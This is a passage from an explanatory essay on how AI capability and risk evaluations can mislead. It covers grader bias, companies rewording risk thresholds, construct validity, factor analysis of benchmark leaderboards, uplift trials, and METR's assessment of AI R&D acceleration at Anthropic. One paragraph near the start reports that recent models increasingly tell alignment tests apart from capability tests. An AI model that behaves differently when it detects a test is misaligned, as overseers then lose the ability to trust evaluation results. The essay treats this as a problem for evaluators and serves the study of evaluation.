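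Experts can avoid this circularity by marking some of the answers themselves. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit that found flawed materials or scoring in all six physics benchmarks it examined. Faults in the benchmarks themselves, such as wrong solutions and ambiguous questions, accounted for 63% of the audited error cases, and grading mistakes were the main problem on two of the six. The models were considerably better at physics than their published scores suggested. Auditors should also check some of the answers marked correct, because an audit of failures alone can only raise a score.

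Regnault's method is cheaper. He compared thermometers made of different glass at the same temperature, and evaluators can similarly compare different graders on the same answers. If P leads Q under a grader from P's family but not under graders from two unrelated families, the lead probably came from the grader. If all three agree, the result is more credible, but they may still share a mistake learned from the same websites. It is therefore worth paying people to mark a sample, at least when a release decision depends on the result.

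Every test also assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere, and the score can't confirm this. In November 2026, METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability, so evidence of safety has to come partly from outside the test.

### Rewording a threshold after a model meets it

A company may find that a model meets the wording of a threshold but doesn't seem dangerous, and then change the wording, as Anthropic did with its upper threshold for biological weapons. The reasoning can go round in a circle:

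1. The model meets the threshold.
2. The model isn't dangerous, so the wording must be wrong.
3. Under the new wording, the model doesn't meet the threshold.
4. So the model isn't dangerous.

The last line only repeats what the second line assumed. If the company has separate evidence for the second line, such as trials in which novices with the model still failed, the rewording may be a real correction, but the evidence for safety comes from the trials, not the new threshold. Without such evidence, the threshold doesn't limit the company, because the company can reword it whenever a model reaches it.

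Scientists also changed their definitions after awkward results, and they were often right to. Thermometer-makers used boiling water as a fixed point until De Luc showed how unreliable it could be. He spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which, Granados Mateo recounts, then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists came to prefer the temperature of the steam at standard pressure because it was more reliable. Anyone with a flask and a thermometer could check the reason for the change, and nobody's product depended on the answer.

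A company can't easily remove its interest in the answer, but Bridgman's rule about overlapping methods suggests a way to check the change. The company can apply both the old and the new wording to a dozen earlier models and publish the results. The revision looks like an improvement if the verdicts differ for several models, including some of its rivals', and outside experts find the new verdicts more sensible. If the verdicts differ only for the model the company is about to release, the revision looks like an exemption for that model.

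Before it tests its next model, the company should also say what result would count as crossing the new threshold. It should label each rating with the version of the policy it used, because a new wording is strictly a new concept. "Below the threshold" may mean something different in June than it did in April.

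## What evidence shows that a level means something outside the test?

A company can label its ratings carefully, keep its wording fixed and still be wrong about what the ratings mean. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to gather evidence for it when the property cannot be observed directly and no single outcome defines it. They called such a property a construct. Anxiety and an AI system's general capability are both examples.

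Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test, X. Students with high scores on X sweat more from their palms when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 0.50). That correlation is enough to predict sweaty palms, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students also take failure badly. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add findings that, taken together, can be explained by anxiety but not by ambition. Scores on X correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class.

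Cronbach and Meehl argue that researchers can never prove an interpretation of this kind but have to give it up if its predictions keep failing. The table shows how the main kinds of evidence apply to a "High" rating in biology.

| Kind of evidence | What would support the rating |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the property | The tests sample every stage of the work that a novice would have to get through |
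| Agreement with related tests | Models that do well on virology troubleshooting also do well on laboratory tests by other authors |
| Divergence from unrelated tests | The biology scores don't simply repeat the models' scores in law or history |
| Prediction of outcomes | Novices succeed more often in the laboratory with models that score higher |

Cronbach and Meehl treated a test's coverage and its prediction of a specific outcome as separate kinds of validation, but psychologists now usually count both as evidence of construct validity.

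They also discuss coaching pupils for a test. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test may still be a good measure of ability, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on material resembling a benchmark, an evaluator can check whether the model also improved at the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

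### Agreement between tests

Two tests can agree because they share a method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The classmates had probably recorded a general impression of each child more than either trait.

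Campbell and Fiske's conclusion fits the earlier example of Avogadro's constant, where agreement was stronger evidence because the methods had little in common. If two multiple-choice science tests rank models alike, that shows little more than that the result is repeatable. If a multiple-choice test predicted which models help novices grow cells, that would be much stronger evidence that its scores mean something outside the test.

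Scores on tests meant to measure different abilities can also agree too closely. In the 1930s, psychologists gave up on a test of "social intelligence" because its parts were no more closely related to one another than to parts of a test of mental alertness. In the figures that Campbell and Fiske reproduce, the average correlation was 0.28 among the social intelligence parts and 0.33 between those parts and the mental alertness parts. A separate "cybersecurity" score for AI models would have the same problem if it always rose and fell with their general score.

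Model rankings tend to change less than scores when the test changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark on which models identify what is in a photograph. When researchers rebuilt it by following the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. This is reassuring for someone choosing the best model, but less so for a company whose risk threshold depends on a cut-off such as 54%, because a rebuilt test could put the same model on the other side of the cut-off.

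### How often do benchmark makers check?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, screened papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers then examined 445 benchmarks in depth. The earlier figures on poorly defined benchmarks come from this review. Of the benchmarks examined, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, according to Zhu's (2026) summary in *One Capability or Many*, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

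Sampling error affects even simple rankings. On a test of 100 independent questions, a model that scores 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A three-point lead on such a test could easily be due to chance.

The review counted the evidence that benchmark makers reported, so some benchmarks whose makers reported none may still be good, but readers can't tell which ones from the papers. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for makers of new benchmarks that includes supplying this evidence.

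### Separating ability from size

Tests can also agree because some other factor affects all the scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes with reading ability because both increase with age. Model size has a similar effect on language models' scores, since models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) tend to do better at nearly everything.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis released publicly in February 2026, Kearns (2025) tries to separate the two. The data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and include their scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning and language tasks.

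Psychologists would normally use factor analysis, which identifies a few hidden abilities, called factors, that would explain why test scores rise and fall together. The method doesn't account for model size. Factor analysis of the leaderboard gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, but that factor largely tracked the number of parameters. Computer scientists would normally use scaling laws, which predict performance from size. A newer version condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict other scores. Kearns objects that this version doesn't account for measurement error, so it counts the quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

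Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model combines the two approaches:

model size → capabilities → benchmark scores, with some error

Size can raise a model's capabilities, but two models of the same size can still differ. A statistical method that reflects this fitted the data better than factor analysis, after allowing for its complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar kinds of test more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

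Model size accounts for only part of the agreement between tests. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If the tests had nothing else in common, it would have fallen to about zero. The models seem to differ in something broader than skill at single tests, but all of this evidence comes from benchmark scores, so it can't show that the capabilities predict anything a user would notice.

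### One capability or many?

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The August 2026 study asks whether tests of paid work measure anything that other tests miss. It uses the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026, and relies mainly on 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. (One model can have several entries, at different effort settings.)

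Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic". GDPval contains professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 contains command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking contain customer-service tasks that require tools. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before looking at the results.

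The structural test uses factor analysis to check whether the economic benchmarks share an ability of their own. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and it rose with release date (R² = 0.505). Removing the date trend from every benchmark cut its share to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points and reported the 14.9-point result as a failure. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the result is weak evidence for or against the prediction.

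Zhu decided how many factors were real by comparing the strength of each with what random numbers would produce. The strengths add up to 12 because each of the 12 benchmarks contributes 1. The second factor's strength was 0.91, below the 1.57 it had to exceed to count. Under this rule, which was fixed in advance, there was no separate economic ability, even after Zhu removed the date trend. The four economic benchmarks did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but the rule did not justify using three.

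Zhu tested prediction by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The simple method used each model's average score, and the richer one used the model's scores on three factors.

| Prediction based on | Variation explained in the hidden economic scores |
|---|---|
| One average score | 77.1% |
| Three factors | 80.8% |

The richer method reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The improvement was clear on three of the four benchmarks, but on τ²-Bench it could have been due to chance.

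Factor analysis found one ability, yet three factors predicted better than one number. A decathlon shows how both can be true. An athlete's total score predicts most of their shot put result, but knowing that they are strong but slow can improve the prediction a little, even if throwing events don't stand out as a separate group in the results. Zhu's structural test requires a second factor to be stronger than random noise would produce in a sample of 96, while the predictive test requires only a small, consistent gain.

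The gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special, because three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks slightly more, by 0.048 on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Hiding all four together would have been a harder test. The result also depends on the statistical method. Methods based on decision trees reversed it, although they fitted the economic scores less well.

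The average explains 77% of the variation, which is encouraging for someone who wants one number, but much of that comes from comparing models of different ages. A buyer usually chooses between models on sale at the same time. If the explained variation were only a third as large among models from a single month, and the unexplained variation stayed the same, the average would explain 0.257 / (0.257 + 0.229), or about 53%. A single number is therefore a better guide to AI's progress since last year than to which of this month's models suits a particular job. Zhu recommends showing the separate scores too, which seems right.

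### Paid work

In the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

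These results modestly support the capability indices. Fable 5.2 also led the Artificial Analysis index in November, so two quite different methods ranked the same model first. The results don't support the size of the gaps between models, since Fable 5.2's twofold lead over Opus 5.5 depends on which projects are in the index.

What 41.3% is worth depends on the client. Say a freelancer charges $600, an agent costs $30 to run, and checking the agent's work costs $100. A client who tries the agent first and hires the freelancer only if it fails pays, on average,

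$30 + $100 + (1 − success rate) × $600

At a success rate of 2.5%, this comes to $715, so the client would do better to hire the freelancer immediately. At 21% it is $604, almost the same as not using AI, and at 41.3% it is about $482. With these invented prices, most of the progress from 2.5% to 21% would save the client nothing.

The Remote Labor Index is more independent of the capability indices than another exam would be, because demand from paying clients shaped its tasks. It is still a benchmark, and developers can now target its fixed set of projects. Freelance projects also come with a brief, whereas in many jobs much of the work is finding out what somebody wants.

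### People with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure uplift without a benchmark. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or which tasks it may be used for, and compare the results with and without it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the developers took 20% longer with AI. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released as the trial began, had a time horizon of about an hour by METR's estimate. The two results are compatible because experienced developers, unlike the people METR timed to measure task length, may already know a project well enough to need little help. A one-hour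 horizon therefore does not mean that a model will save a programmer an hour.

That result is now old, and repeating the trial has proved difficult. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably makes the measured speed-up too small. If AI saves half of developers 50% of their time and the other half 10%, the average saving is 30%, but a trial without the first group would measure only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

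Biology trials have a more ordinary problem, which is size. Take the earlier example in which 20% of novices succeed alone and 30% succeed with a model. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 13.6 percentage points

In a small trial, the 95% interval around a ten-point uplift could run from about −17 to +37 points. Researchers would need roughly 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that uplift. Small trials such as Anthropic's studies of laboratory protocols can reveal a very large uplift, but failing to find one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

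Surveys are quicker. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made their work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question, and made them three times as fast. METR expected the figure for speed to be higher, since people can do low-value work faster too. It also gives some tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's own staff survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Surveys don't depend on benchmark questions, but people who have seen steep charts of AI progress may report the speed-up they expect.

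Records of finished work avoid that problem, but using them to estimate research output requires assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled researchers' effective output, although some METR colleagues disagree. Coding is only part of research, so the estimate depends on how research output grows with the amount of code. If it grew with the cube root, for instance, eight times the code would mean twice the research. Kwa's calculation also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If the new code were twice as long for the same work, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and research output would be only about 1.6 times as large.

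### An outside look at Anthropic

METR's most ambitious check so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), combined several of these sources. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

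METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the increase were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the added speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

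It is easy to overlook the qualification about well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a finding about everything the systems do.

The main public evidence is the AECI:

| Analysis of the AECI | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
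| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Unreleased models also affect the estimate, which was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

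Although the evaluator is independent of Anthropic, the index still depends on the tests, so a steeper AECI can't show that the AECI measures progress. Interpreting the slope also assumes that equal distances on the index represent equal gains in capability, which Lewis disputes. The interviews and internal records could help check whether the index measures progress, since they don't depend on the same questions.

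Most readers can't use that check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible and has a safety argument behind it. METR could still give its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say which conclusions depended on redacted material. But it reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can see which one METR chose but can't test the others. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further, one of the most important questions in the assessment.

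There is still reason to give METR's judgement some weight, because it didn't simply endorse Anthropic's position. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, but said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

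The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. The public estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. Having a second outside team with the same access assess the hidden evidence before seeing METR's conclusion would test the rating better than a more precise AECI would.
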